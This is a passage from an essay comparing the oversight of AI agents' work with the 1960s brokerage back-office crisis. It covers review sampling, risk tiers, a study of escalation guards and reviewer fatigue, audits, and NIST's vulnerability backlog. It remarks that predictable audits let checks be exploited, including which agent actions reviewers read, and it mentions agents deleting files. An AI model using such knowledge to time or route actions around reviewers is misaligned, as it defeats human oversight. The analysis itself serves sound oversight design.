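Any such limit can sacrifice useful work. If an agent's changes are nearly always harmless and easy to undo, stopping it until someone has read them all may do more harm than the occasional mistake, so it makes sense to let some work through with less review. This argument is weaker for work that could do serious damage, because a careful company gets little value from a change to its payment system until someone has read it.

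People may also move the work elsewhere. An employee whose agent is paused might use one that the company does not monitor, and an author who has reached one site's limit can post on another. The exchanges and the NASD reduced this problem in 1968 by closing together on Wednesdays, so that investors could not switch from the exchanges to the over-the-counter market. Authors and employees usually have more alternatives than those investors did.

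Competition is the hardest problem in slowing new work. A broker that turned away orders in 1968 lost commissions to its rivals. Many brokers still cut back their over-the-counter business voluntarily, and the exchange could impose limits on those that refused. Companies that use AI agents rarely have a common supervisor with that power. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but Naito points out that such rules do not specify how review capacity should keep up with growing volume.

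A company still has a good reason to limit its agents when their mistakes would harm the company itself, for example when they work on its own billing software. If customers or strangers would bear most of the harm, the company gains less from pausing and still loses time to its competitors.

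## Deciding what gets reviewed

A company that limits how much its AI agents produce may still have more work than its reviewers can read closely. The ten reviewers in the earlier example need half an hour to review a change properly, so they can handle 80 of the 160 changes that arrive each day. They could spend 15 minutes on every change, review 80 at random, review the 80 that look most dangerous, or start with those that have waited longest.

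### Four uses of the same hours

Suppose 8 of the 160 changes are faulty. A reviewer catches 80 percent of the faults in half an hour and 50 percent in a quarter of an hour, and the 80 riskiest-looking changes include 6 of the 8 faulty ones. With these invented figures, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Faults caught on an average day | What it protects | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|---|
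| Everything, briefly | 4.0 | Every change gets some check | Faults that take time to find |
| A random half | 3.2 | Knowledge of the overall error rate | Any particular dangerous change |
| The riskiest half | 4.8 | Against harms that somebody foresaw | Dangers that look routine |
| The oldest first | 3.2 | People who have waited longest | Urgent new work |

Brief reading does better here than reviewing a random half because it finds half the faults in a quarter of an hour. If it found fewer than 40 percent, reviewing a random half would be better. Brief reading also tends to miss the same kinds of fault each time. A reviewer may notice a deleted test in a few minutes but overlook a mistake that appears only when two parts of a program run together.

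To choose the riskiest changes, somebody has to be able to recognize them. If the 80 included only 5 of the faulty ones, reviewers would catch 4, the same number as with brief reading. The results would also be a poor guide to the agents' overall error rate, because the reviewed changes would not be typical.

Reviewing in order of age is fair to the people waiting, but it fails when work keeps arriving faster than reviewers can handle it. After ten days, this team would be reading changes from the fifth day. A dangerous change submitted on the tenth day would wait ten days for review.

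### What a random sample can catch

Suppose reviewers check a share f of the work, chosen at random, and catch a bad item with probability s when they check it. Their chance of catching any particular bad item is f × s. If there are k bad items, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − fs)^k

If reviewers check 5 percent of the work and catch 60 percent of the bad items they check, each bad item has a 3 percent chance of being caught (fs = 0.03). With 20 bad items, reviewers have a 46 percent chance of catching at least one. That chance reaches 95 percent at about 99 bad items.

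Catching at least one is a modest success, since on average the team catches only 0.6 of the 20 mistakes. Sampling works best against mistakes that agents keep repeating, because if all 20 have the same cause, finding one can lead the team to the rest.

Sampling works badly against a single irreversible act, such as deleting a database that has no backup. Because the act happens only once (k = 1), the chance of catching it is 3 percent. Checking half the work would raise this to 30 percent and checking everything to 60 percent, provided the check comes before the act.

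Sampling is much better at estimating error rates than at preventing rare disasters. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a month, and reviewers check 500 and find 6 faulty. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the faults in the changes they check, the sample probably contained about 10, which implies about 200 among all the changes. With so few faults found, the total could plausibly be from 70 to 440. Even if the reviewers had found none, there could still be about 100. A clean sample can show that faults are uncommon, but it cannot rule out a disaster.

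### Risk tiers

A company can combine these methods by dividing the work into tiers according to how much harm a mistake could do. The team with 80 reviews a day might spend them like this:

| Tier | Items a day | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo, such as payments and deletions | 20 | 40, with two people checking each item |
| Ordinary changes | 60 | 32, chosen at random |
| Trivial changes | 80 | 8, chosen at random |

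Two reviewers who each catch 80 percent of faults would together catch 96 percent if their mistakes were unrelated. The real figure would be lower, because whatever misleads one reviewer often misleads the other. Still, once people review every item in a tier, adding a second reviewer is one of the few ways to improve the chance of catching a single faulty, irreversible act.

Reviewing the eight trivial changes each day tests the sorting. If reviewers find a dangerous change among them, the company knows that its tiers are wrong. Confirming that the tiers are right would take a long time. After 20 working days the team would have checked 160 trivial changes, and even if it had found nothing dangerous, as many as 2 percent of the changes in that tier could still be dangerous.

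### The attention budget

Each item that a company puts in a higher tier leaves its reviewers less attention for the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a budget. The agent's "guard", a program that decides whether an action can proceed or needs a human decision, draws on that budget whenever it escalates an action. A guard that escalates 500 actions a day may be less safe than one that escalates five, because by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer may be approving out of habit.

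Turan labeled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, judging 42 safe, 52 in need of approval, and 31 too dangerous to allow. The set was deliberately difficult and included 54 ambiguous actions (such as installing a software package), 23 disguised or adversarial ones, and 12 that looked alarming but were harmless.

To see whether reviewers would agree on these labels, Turan had a language model play three of them: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Turan measured their agreement with κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance:

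κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two reviewers would agree on 40 percent of the actions by chance and agreed on 71 percent, κ would be 0.52. Turan found the same value for the three reviewers together, which is usually considered moderate. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well, with a κ of 0.71, but the pragmatic reviewer's agreement with the other two was only 0.42 and 0.47. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The majority matched Turan's own label 74 percent of the time.

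The reviewers disagreed mostly about how much risk to tolerate, which a company could partly settle by writing down its policy. But they were three versions of a language model that Turan had instructed to differ, so their κ is weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree.

The guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalated those at or above a threshold. Turan set the penalty at 1 point for a needless request, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through a forbidden one. Escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty, but these values nearly guarantee that result. Letting through a single forbidden action would add 49 points compared with escalating it, more than the 42 points saved by letting all 42 safe actions proceed. Using a stronger model to score the actions helped only slightly.

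Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. After ℓ requests, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches everything for the first C requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until it reaches 20 percent. Turan tried three values of C:

| Reviewer's capacity C | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the guard escalates everything |
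|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, the simulated reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions when the guard let some actions proceed without asking. But the safest share to escalate was still high. With a capacity of 10, it was 80 requests, eight times what the reviewer could handle reliably. The model therefore gives little support for escalating only a handful of actions. Escalating less helps only if the actions the guard leaves out are mostly harmless.

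Turan's result comes from a simulation, not a trial with people, and Turan acknowledges that it follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue. Automation research gives good reason to expect reviewers' attention to lapse, but nobody has shown that it lapses according to this formula. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes while fresh, which is too optimistic, and never recovers by resting, which is too pessimistic. It also has to answer every request, whereas a company that pauses its agents until the reviewer is ready could escalate more requests without the same loss of attention.

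### Surprise audits that surprised few people

A certificate at a 1960s brokerage firm was either in the vault or missing, so auditors did not have to agree on what was risky. Their difficulty was timing. The New York Stock Exchange required firms that dealt with the public to have an unannounced audit once a year. After a six-month investigation for the New York Attorney General, Clurman (1971) called the surprise audit "a farce, with little surprise to anyone" in *The Auditors of Wall Street*.

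The accountants who carried out the audits told the investigators that they had between one day's and nine months' notice. A large firm's audit could require hundreds of people to count securities, and a few sometimes arrived five days early to prepare. The firm had to find them desks and warn its own employees about overtime.

A firm could also narrow down the date of its audit. The auditor chose one third of the year for the audit, and the exchange usually required the firm to prepare its own special report in each of the other two. A firm that had filed reports in the first two thirds therefore knew that the audit would come between September and December. Auditors were busy with other clients from November to February, and at firms with retail customers they set the audit for the date of the monthly customer statements. That left two likely dates, one in September and one in October,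 out of roughly 250 working days.

Clurman found a case in which an employee stole securities right after an audit, knowing that no outsider would count them again for at least nine months. People can exploit a check if they can predict when an audit will happen or which of an agent's actions a reviewer will read.

Clurman wanted every month to have an equal chance of selection. This would have made the first audit harder to predict, but with only one audit per calendar year, a firm audited in January would have known it was safe until the next January. Clurman's better alternative was a regular annual audit plus surprise counts by outsiders. These counts could come at any time, even a week apart, so no firm could be sure of a quiet period after one.

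The other problem was that each firm hired its own auditor. Clurman concluded that management had far too much influence over the audits and recommended that an outside agency choose the auditors. For three years in a row, the auditors of one large firm told the firm and its regulators about serious weaknesses in its accounting system and in how it safeguarded securities. Customers received a balance sheet with a favorable opinion, in which the auditors said they had reviewed these systems but left out what they had found.

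The SEC doubted that customers would understand the full technical reports, and noted that anyone could request them. These were reasonable grounds for not sending customers every detail, but they did not justify omitting a plain statement that the firm's controls were inadequate. A company that reviews its own AI agents similarly controls who checks them and who learns the results.

Auditors also depended on the overloaded back offices they were checking. Clurman describes one auditor who had to stop because the firm had too few clerks to help. The auditor never finished the work, and the firm went bankrupt.

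### Counting every security each quarter

Among the firms that answered Clurman's questionnaire, annual audits found missing securities worth $97 million in 1968, $89 million in 1969 and $52 million in 1970. But as long as 22 months could pass between two audits.

In November 1971 the SEC adopted Rule 17a-13, which required brokers to count all the securities in their possession every quarter. They also had to verify securities that were elsewhere, such as those held by a transfer agent, pledged to a bank as collateral for a loan, or still owed by another broker. A firm could count everything on one date or, under certain conditions, work through the full list in stages.

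The people who did the count were not supposed to be people who normally handled securities or kept the records. The firm then compared the count with its books and had seven days to record any difference it could not explain. Many firms had put old errors aside until trading slowed down, and the deadline made this harder to do.

The quarterly count was faster but somewhat less independent, since a firm's own employees could do it. It was also predictable, but it covered every security, so no certificate could be missed because it was left out of a sample. A thief could still act the day after a count, but would have about three months before the next one, compared with nine or more under the old system.

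A company could do something similar for its AI agents' actions that leave a definite trace, such as payments, deleted files and changes to access rights. Someone who does not run the agents would regularly compare the complete list of these actions with the agents' logs and record any that nobody could explain. This would reveal a payment missing from the logs, but someone would still have to judge whether a logged payment was a mistake.

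### How the United States chooses which software flaws to analyze

When researchers or companies report a security flaw in software, it normally receives a number in a public catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, copies these entries into its National Vulnerability Database. NIST analysts used to study every entry and add a severity score and a list of affected products. Companies use this information to decide which flaws to fix first.

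The contract for this work lapsed in February 2024, and a backlog formed. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. NIST had promised to clear it by the end of September 2024, which would have required about 6,200 analyses a month, but it never completed more than 5,000 in a month. The inspectors estimated that even a fully trained team working on nothing else could have completed only about 5,300 a month.

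On April 15, 2026, NIST (2026) gave up trying to analyze everything. Its analysts had completed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown faster. The agency now gives priority to three groups, which it describes in NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*:

- flaws that attackers are known to be using, which it aims to analyze within one business day of their listing as such
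- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, such as programs that run with special privileges or control access to data

All other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST marks them as lowest priority and does not schedule them for immediate analysis. It also moved its older backlog into a "Not Scheduled" category and stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the organization submitting a flaw had already provided one.

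In May the inspectors projected that the year's total of new flaws would pass 60,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the total had reached about 100,000 by mid-November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. At its 2025 pace, NIST could analyze fewer than four in ten of the new flaws.

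Serious flaws have also increased. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws from notable organizations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the previous monthly record. But according to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers use has held steady at about 1.4 percent, which is a good reason to be selective.

NIST's first priority is flaws that attackers have already used. This criterion has the strongest evidence behind it, but it comes too late to protect the first victims. The other two priority groups compensate by covering software where an attack would do the most damage. Ranking flaws is also of little use unless analysts get to the top ones quickly. Before the new policy, NIST already favored flaws that attackers were using but had set no deadline for them. The inspectors considered one weekday a reasonable limit and found that NIST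 had missed it for 34 percent of the 226 such flaws they examined.

Choosing by severity score alone would be simpler but would miss many flaws that attackers use. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, examined 400,837 flaws for a small consultancy, which later corrected some of its figures. The 13 percent that scored 9 or higher included 36 percent of the 1,733 flaws known to have been used in attacks. That is almost three times the share a random selection of the same size would include, but it leaves out most of the flaws used in attacks. About one in nine of the 1,733 scored below 7, a common cutoff for deciding what to fix. Scores often rise after publication, so the original scores may have been an even worse guide.

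People also disagree about the scores. When several of the inspectors' staff scored flaws independently, their results were consistent only 12 percent of the time. NIST replied that its analysts have months of training and double-check every score. Its analysts are therefore probably more consistent than the inspectors' staff, but the 12 percent figure shows how much a score can depend on who assigns it.

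NIST is looking for ways to automate more of the work. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reports that in August the agency asked the public 30 questions about how to use AI and automation in the database.

NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and it relies on users to request an analysis by email. But users have to recognize that a flaw may be important before they can ask, and the analysis was partly meant to help them do that. NIST could estimate how many important flaws it misses by also having analysts study a small random sample of the unscheduled flaws. A company that sees "Not Scheduled" beside a flaw at least knows that it has to investigate for itself, whereas people relying on an agent's work get no such warning when the review was only nominal.

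## How brokerage firms failed and why their regulators acted late

Customers of an overloaded brokerage firm could not see how well it had checked its work. A firm that had lost track of their shares could keep taking orders and sending bills for a year or more. Most of the firms that failed did so in 1970, after the industry had brought the paperwork under control.

### From backlog to insolvency

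The backlog cost firms money. A firm still owed customers any shares its clerks lost, so it had to buy replacements. It also had to pay for overtime, new clerks and computers. Many firms had leased and furnished extra branches to bring in more orders, and the SEC pointed out that these costs continued when trading slowed.

In 1968, commissions from heavy trading hid much of the damage. Average daily volume on the NYSE then fell from 13 million shares in 1968 to 11.4 million in 1969 and to less than 11 million in the first eight months of 1970. According to the staff of the House Special Subcommittee on Investigations, the average member firm earned a 9.9 percent profit on its commission business in 1968 and lost 2.9 percent in 1969. Among firms with more than $20 million in commissions, 31 of 38 were profitable in 1968, but only 12 of 32 were in 1969.

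Fixed costs explain how a modest fall in trading could cause such losses. Suppose a firm earns $100 million in commissions and spends $90.1 million. If its commissions fall by 12 percent, as share volume did in 1969, and it cannot cut costs, it loses $2.1 million, or 2.4 percent of its reduced income. That is close to the real average, although real firms cut some costs and their income did not move exactly with share volume.

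The House staff found that firms had planned only for growth. When trading fell in 1969, they treated the decline as temporary. By April 1970, two-thirds of NYSE members with public customers were losing money on their commission business.

### Capital that could leave

A firm with enough capital could have survived a bad year or two, but much of a broker's capital was not permanent. Partners could often take their money out. Other people made subordinated loans, which the firm would repay only after its customers and other creditors if it failed. Many contributors put in shares instead of cash, so their contributions lost value when the market fell. The total capital of NYSE members with public customers dropped from $4.0 billion at the end of 1968 to $3.1 billion two years later.

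A hypothetical firm shows how these losses combined. It has net capital of $6 million and debts that stay at $100 million. The exchange limits the net capital ratio to 2,000 percent.

| Event | Net capital ($ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6.0 | 1,667% |
| The firm buys $300,000 of missing securities | 5.7 | 1,754% |
| It loses $300,000 on commission business | 5.4 | 1,852% |
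| Shares it holds as capital lose $300,000 in value | 5.1 | 1,961% |
| A lender withdraws $300,000 | 4.8 | 2,083% |

The four losses together put the firm over the limit, but any three of them would have left it within the rules.

The SEC's capital rule did not let a firm repay a subordinated loan if that would leave it with too little capital. The exchange's rule allowed such repayments, provided the firm kept enough assets to pay its other debts. Some lenders could withdraw their money on 90 days' notice, and a few on three days' notice. A lender who suspected trouble therefore had good reason to withdraw before the others.

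When the SEC urged the exchange to stop these withdrawals, the exchange's lawyer replied in November 1970 that the exchange could not rewrite valid contracts. The lawyer added that stricter terms might deter new lenders and cost firms a tax deduction on the interest. These were real obstacles, but the exchange had approved the contracts and could have insisted on better terms before the crisis.

Some firms increased their net capital by selling their furniture to affiliates and leasing it back. Cash counted toward net capital but desks and fixtures did not, so a firm would set up an affiliate that borrowed from a bank to buy them. The exchange found in December 1969 that 49 of 445 members had such affiliates. Ten of the 49 would have fallen short of the capital requirement if the exchange had treated each firm and its affiliate as one business.

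The failures came so late partly because commissions kept weak firms going while the backlog was at its worst, and because firms wrote off some old errors only after they gave up trying to resolve them. The exchange also kept firms open that were already breaking its rules. Its liquidators closed ten firms in all. One began liquidation in 1968, two in late 1969, and seven in 1970.

### Dempsey-Tegeler

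A June 1969 audit of Dempsey-Tegeler found that its missing securities were worth about twice its net worth. That October the SEC was considering how to protect the firm's customers, possibly by asking a court for a receiver, an official who takes control of a firm's assets. The exchange had a trust fund for such cases, and on October 29 the SEC asked it exactly how much money it would commit to the firm's customers and creditors.

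In its reply two days later, which the SEC printed in *Self-Regulation*, the exchange did not name a figure. It warned that asking for a receiver could cause "a truly chaotic situation", freeze customers' cash and securities, and end the firm's bank credit. It also pointed out that the fund's trustees always stopped spending once anyone began bankruptcy or receivership proceedings. The SEC therefore could not go to court without risking the money most likely to protect the customers.

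In the same letter, the exchange called the risk that Dempsey-Tegeler would not meet its commitments "slight". It is hard to see how it could have done so after the June audit. The firm went into liquidation in 1970, and by July 1971 the exchange had advanced or committed $21.8 million to it, more than to any other firm. The falling market and the expense of liquidation may account for some of that sum, so it does not show how much the delay cost.

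### McDonnell

McDonnell & Co. was in the middle of its troubled computer conversion when auditors examined its position as of October 31, 1968. They found net capital of $3.8 million and a ratio of 3,027 percent, which left the firm about $2 million short of the requirement. By the end of January 1969, the exchange put the ratio at 3,825 percent.

In November 1968 the firm began offering non-voting shares to about 80 of its "key employees". By May, 59 of them had bought shares for $1.3 million. Some were salespeople who were neither officers nor supervisors. According to the SEC, the firm never told any of them the results of the October audit.

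Even the full $1.3 million would not have covered the October shortfall, so the employees were buying into a firm that would still have been breaking the capital rule. The SEC sued McDonnell and its head, T. Murray McDonnell, for selling unregistered securities and fraud. Both accepted a permanent injunction without admitting or denying the charges.

McDonnell's liquidation began in 1970, more than a year after the October audit, and the exchange's fund had committed $8.4 million to it by July 1971. The case is the most direct example of how poor record-keeping could leave a firm searching for capital, and of how the people it asked for money could know less about its condition than its regulators did.

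### Goodbody and its rescue

Goodbody & Co., a much larger firm, described itself in 1970 as the third-largest retail brokerage in the country. Its missing securities came to about two-thirds of its net worth, but its official capital ratio was still just within the limit.

In March 1970 the firm wrote to its subordinated lenders after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was losing money. It confirmed a loss of about $1.5 million in the first two months of the year but said that its capital exceeded $65 million and that it hoped to break even by April. In a second letter, on April 29, it blamed "baseless rumors" and said it had a record amount of capital. The letters, as the SEC printed them, do not mention the missing securities.

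The lenders stayed at first, and their loans even increased. Then they began to leave:

| End of month | Partners' equity ($ million) | Subordinated borrowings ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | 17.7 | 48.9 |
| March 1970 | 16.1 | 57.3 |
| June 1970 | 12.6 | 47.6 |
| October 1970 | 11.7 | 33.3 |

The SEC suggested that insiders were taking their own money out while the firm was urging lenders to leave theirs in. The partners' equity fell by $5.2 million in the first half of 1970, even though 19 new partners brought in $862,000. The partners' cash balances accounted for about $2.0 million of the fall, and a drop in share prices would not reduce those by itself. The value of their exchange memberships accounted for another $1.9 million, so market losses were probably also a major cause. The figures support the SEC's suspicion but do not show how much the partners withdrew.

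Goodbody was too big for the exchange's trust fund. Together with Francis I. duPont & Company, it had more than 500,000 customer accounts, while all the liquidations the exchange assisted involved a total of about 200,000. The exchange persuaded Merrill Lynch, the largest broker, to take over Goodbody by promising to cover certain losses up to $30 million. The exchange's members approved the promise by more than six to one, although a levy on their commissions would pay for it.

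Merrill Lynch put money into Goodbody in November and completed the takeover on December 11, 1970. The other members were paying for a competitor's mistakes, but the collapse of a firm that size would have left many of them with undelivered securities and might have frightened their own customers.

### How many firms disappeared

Estimates of the damage range from 13 firms to more than 160, because they count different things. These are the New York Stock Exchange's figures for its own members:

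| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 160 | Firms that closed, merged or passed to another firm before federal insurance for customers began |
| 129 | Firms that did so in 1969 and 1970 |
| 17 | Firms whose severe financial trouble drew wide public attention |
| 13 | Liquidations that the exchange assisted, all of them among the 17 |

Of the other four firms whose troubles became public, Kleiner, Bell & Co. and Charles Plohn liquidated without the exchange's money. Outsiders saved Goodbody and duPont from liquidation.

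The SEC's published membership totals can be used to check the larger numbers. Adding each year's new members to the total at the start of the year, then subtracting the total at the end, gives 48 departures in 1969 and 79 in 1970, or 127 in all, almost the same as the exchange's 129.

The exchange did not say when its count of more than 160 departures began. By the same method, 152 firms left between 1968 and 1970, and 184 between 1967 and 1970, so the count probably began before 1968. Adding up the types of departure also gives slightly more than 160. The exchange said that some 80 firms dissolved, retired or wound themselves up quietly, and the SEC counted more than a dozen failures and at least seventy mergers or acquisitions from 1967 to 1970.

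Counting all 129 members that left in 1969 and 1970 as failures would exaggerate the crisis. An average of 32 members a year had left between 1963 and 1968, mostly in good times. At that rate, about 64 would have left in 1969 and 1970, half the actual number.

Some mergers were in effect failures. In August 1970 Hayden, Stone transferred the customers of 17 branches to Walston & Co. In September it agreed to hand over 28 more branches and $6 million in cash to a smaller firm, Cogan, Berlind, Weill & Levitt, in return for debt and shares in that firm. The rest of Hayden, Stone became HS Equities, which existed only to sell its assets and pay its debts. For most customers the only change was a new broker, but the exchange's fund had to set aside $9.8 million for HS Equities.

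### A fund that could pay for one large failure

The exchange had created its trust fund after Ira Haupt & Co. failed in November 1963. One of Haupt's customers could not pay for commodity contracts, and the salad oil receipts that secured Haupt's bank loans turned out to be forged. The exchange spent $9.5 million on Haupt's customers. The following year, its members approved a fund of $10 million in cash and $15 million in bank credit for future failures.

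Customers had no right to this money, because the exchange's constitution left every payment to the "sole and absolute discretion" of the trustees. When the exchange suspended First Devonshire Corporation in August 1970, the SEC asked twice what it would do for the customers. The exchange replied that it had made no commitment and would not speculate about one. The SEC went to court two days after the second reply.

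The fund stayed at $25 million, including bank credit, until June 1970, when the exchange added $30 million it had been saving for a building. Dempsey-Tegeler alone eventually needed almost as much as the original fund. By July 1971 the exchange had advanced or committed $74.1 million of the $75 million then available for liquidations. Dempsey-Tegeler, Blair and HS Equities accounted for 63 percent of the $74.1 million.

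### The exchange's case for waiting

The exchange said that enforcing its capital rule strictly would have hurt more customers than it protected. Closing a firm suddenly froze its customers' accounts and left it unable to deliver what it owed other brokers. If the exchange waited, it could move customers to sound firms, find new capital or arrange a merger, and reserve the fund for firms that nobody would take over. It also hoped that the market would recover in time.

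If the exchange had kept deducting missing securities from firms' capital after May 1969, it would have had to act against Blair, Hayden Stone, and Goodbody at about the same time.

The exchange was most patient with duPont. According to *Francis I. duPont & Company*, the exchange let the firm stay in business for more than two years while knowing that it had broken the capital rule several times. In October 1968 the exchange stopped the firm from advertising, opening branches or adding salespeople, but it lifted the restrictions three months later. In March 1970 it fined the firm and three partners a total of $110,000 over customer complaints. At the time, the firm owed its customers and other creditors more than $300 million.

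The exchange also approved duPont's merger with Glore, Forgan in July 1970, and duPont then merged with Hirsch & Company. By the end of July the exchange considered duPont its worst problem. Glore, Forgan had strengthened duPont less than expected and brought its own bookkeeping problems, and Hirsch's former partners could withdraw $2.7 million by the end of the year. In January 1971 duPont had $12.7 million more capital than it needed, but expected its contributors to withdraw $24.8 million by July. A group led by the businessman H. Ross Perot rescued duPont that year with the exchange's backing.

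The SEC accused the exchange of having "merged one cripple into another". Walston, which took over part of Hayden, Stone in August 1970, was itself short of capital. Its employees' pension fund was about to withdraw $9 million, and that month Walston started asking its customers to pledge their securities as capital. Walston nevertheless survived the crisis.

One of these deals helped cause the failure of Robinson & Co. In July 1970 the exchange threatened to suspend the firm unless it sold part of its business to Philips, Appel & Walden by the end of the month. Donald Collins, the receiver who later took charge of Robinson, concluded that the sale had removed liquid assets the firm needed to pay its customers. He believed the exchange was so pleased to have found a solution that it did not check whether the deal could work.

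In its defense, the exchange pointed out that it had kept about 170 firms under special financial watch in 1970, only seven of which still needed it at the end of the year. It also said that no customer of a member firm had lost money through an insolvency in 1969 or 1970. The SEC agreed that the exchange had done much to prevent a calamity, but objected that customers of liquidated and merged firms had gone without their cash or securities for long periods. A customer who could not sell shares in a falling market could lose money even if the firm eventually delivered every share.

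The exchange's case for waiting is strongest for firms that were solvent and needed a few months to raise money or find a partner, but it is weak for Dempsey-Tegeler, whose missing securities exceeded its net worth. Waiting in its case meant gambling on the market, with customers and other members carrying much of the risk. The trust fund was too small to pay for closing several large firms at once, which left the exchange few alternatives. But the exchange had set the fund's size itself, and the money set aside for a building was available before June 1970.

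### Why the SEC did not step in

The SEC had exempted members of the main exchanges from its capital rule because they were subject to the exchanges' rules. It believed firms should deduct missing securities from their capital, but it could not make exempt members do so while the exemption lasted. In 1963 an official study of the securities markets had recommended that the SEC spend less time on exchange members, since the exchanges were supervising them reasonably well.

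When complaints rose in 1967, the SEC at first relied on persuasion. It could have asked courts to stop many of the troubled firms from trading and to appoint receivers, but it was reluctant to do so while the exchange was promising to look after customers in its own way. In March 1969 it began proceedings to decide whether to suspend duPont's registration, but it had still not held a hearing by the end of June 1970. The House staff concluded that the SEC never meant to decide the question, because a suspension would have closed the firm and neither regulator could have handled the consequences.

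The SEC also knew too little. Until the fall of 1970, its files on duPont contained mainly customer complaints and some information about operating problems. The House staff wrote that the exchange had kept the SEC from seeing certain files on member firms and relaxed this practice only in October 1970. By then the exchange had been calculating duPont's capital ratio in several different ways for almost two years.

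This only partly excuses the SEC. The SEC itself had made the rule that created the exemption, and thousands of complaints about one firm were a good reason to demand the files sooner. It was right to criticize the exchange later, but it had accepted the same arrangement when there was still time to change it.

### How much of it the backlog caused

The introduction to the SEC's 1971 study puts inadequate and impermanent capital "first and foremost" among the industry's defects, but its conclusions call the inability to process trades accurately, promptly and cheaply the "primary cause" of the industry's problems. The exchange stressed the fall in trading and prices, and said the need for better capital was perhaps the most important lesson.

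Each organization also stood to gain from its answer. Blaming the market drew attention away from the exchange's supervision. The SEC was asking Congress for more power over the exchanges and the processing of trades, so it had reason to find fault with both.

The House staff studied 46 brokers of all sizes that had closed or merged between 1968 and 1970 and found no common cause. Regulators had recorded every case as a shortage of capital, but the shortages resulted from operating losses, bad management, market conditions, back-office trouble, failed modernization, too little starting money, or fraud. At one Chicago firm, the president had been embezzling for decades. In most cases, the staff could not find out what had caused these problems.

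Most of the costliest failures probably would not have happened without the paperwork backlog. Three firms (Dempsey-Tegeler; Blair; and Hayden, Stone) had more missing securities relative to their net worth than the other large firms the SEC compared, and they later took most of the trust fund's money. The market fall alone cannot explain their failures, because most firms were losing money on commissions in the spring of 1970 and most of them survived.

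But the backlog alone was not enough to make a firm fail either, since Merrill Lynch could easily pay for its missing securities. Firms with thin capital could not absorb their losses, and the falling market determined when they ran out of money. Poor management contributed to both the backlog and the thin capital, since the same partners had spent on branches instead of clerks and relied on capital that could be withdrawn. Assigning each cause a percentage makes little sense, because a firm like the hypothetical one would have stayed within the rules if it had avoided any one of its four losses.

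### Losses from AI agents

Documented harms from AI agents, such as deleted files and the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, resemble the brokers' losses in that nobody able to stop the action did so in time. Otherwise they are more like accidents or thefts, because a single act did the harm immediately. Dempsey-Tegeler, by contrast, failed because thousands of small errors accumulated until it could no longer pay for them.

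A closer match would be a company that put large amounts of poorly reviewed code into use, discovered much later what the faults cost, and by then had too little income to repair them. Faros AI found that incidents per code change more than tripled as teams used more AI, which is consistent with the early part of that sequence. The finding does not establish what the incidents cost or whether they threatened any company's survival.

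Such losses would also be harder to add up. A broker owed each missing share to somebody at a known market price, so an auditor could compare the total with the firm's net worth. A hidden fault in a program usually creates no debt until something breaks, and the eventual loss may be zero or enormous. A company can cut its spending on agents faster than a broker could end a lease, but it would still need people who understood the code well enough to repair it.

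### AI developers that supervise themselves

The New York Stock Exchange belonged to the firms it supervised, so it had to consider what closing one firm would cost the others. AI developers that use their own agents are even less independent of what they oversee. Anthropic, for example, writes most of its code with Claude and decides for itself how closely to review that code. When the exchange restricted one broker, its other members could carry on and perhaps gain some customers, whereas a developer that restricts its own agents slows down its own work.

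A developer can record what its agents do and stop them directly, whereas the exchange depended on reports from member firms that often did not know their own position. Outsiders still depend on what the developer chooses to share. In 1969 the exchange kept some of its files even from the SEC, while Anthropic at least showed METR's researchers the evidence that it redacted from their published assessment. But the SEC could take a brokerage firm to court, as it did with First Devonshire, and METR has no legal power to make Anthropic change anything.

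## Rules that made firms bear the cost of their backlogs

A brokerage firm earned its commission as soon as it carried out an order. If its clerks then lost track of the shares, the cost might not appear for a year or more, and other brokers or the customer bore part of it. Between 1968 and 1972, the exchange, Congress and the SEC made rules that forced the responsible firm to bear more of this cost, and to bear it sooner.

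### Commissions now, costs later

The SEC found that firms chose branch managers mainly for their success at selling and paid them according to their offices' sales. Of the 1970 expenses that exchange members could assign to a function, 55 percent went to sales offices and 14 percent to administration. The number of salespeople grew from 27,896 in 1960 to 49,644 in 1968.

For a long time, partners had little financial reason to change this. Members' losses from errors and bad debts equaled 2.7 percent of their income before partners' pay and taxes in 1965, and 18.8 percent in 1969. Much of the increase came in the last year, when losses rose by 16 percent but income fell by more than half.

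A fail to deliver could even help the broker waiting for the shares. If a customer had paid $5,000 for them, the broker could use the money until the shares arrived and it had to pass the payment on. The broker that had failed to deliver had some reason to hurry, because it was still waiting for its $5,000. A broker in the middle of a chain was waiting for both shares and money, so the delay cost it little unless somebody ordered a buy-in.

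### Mandatory buy-ins

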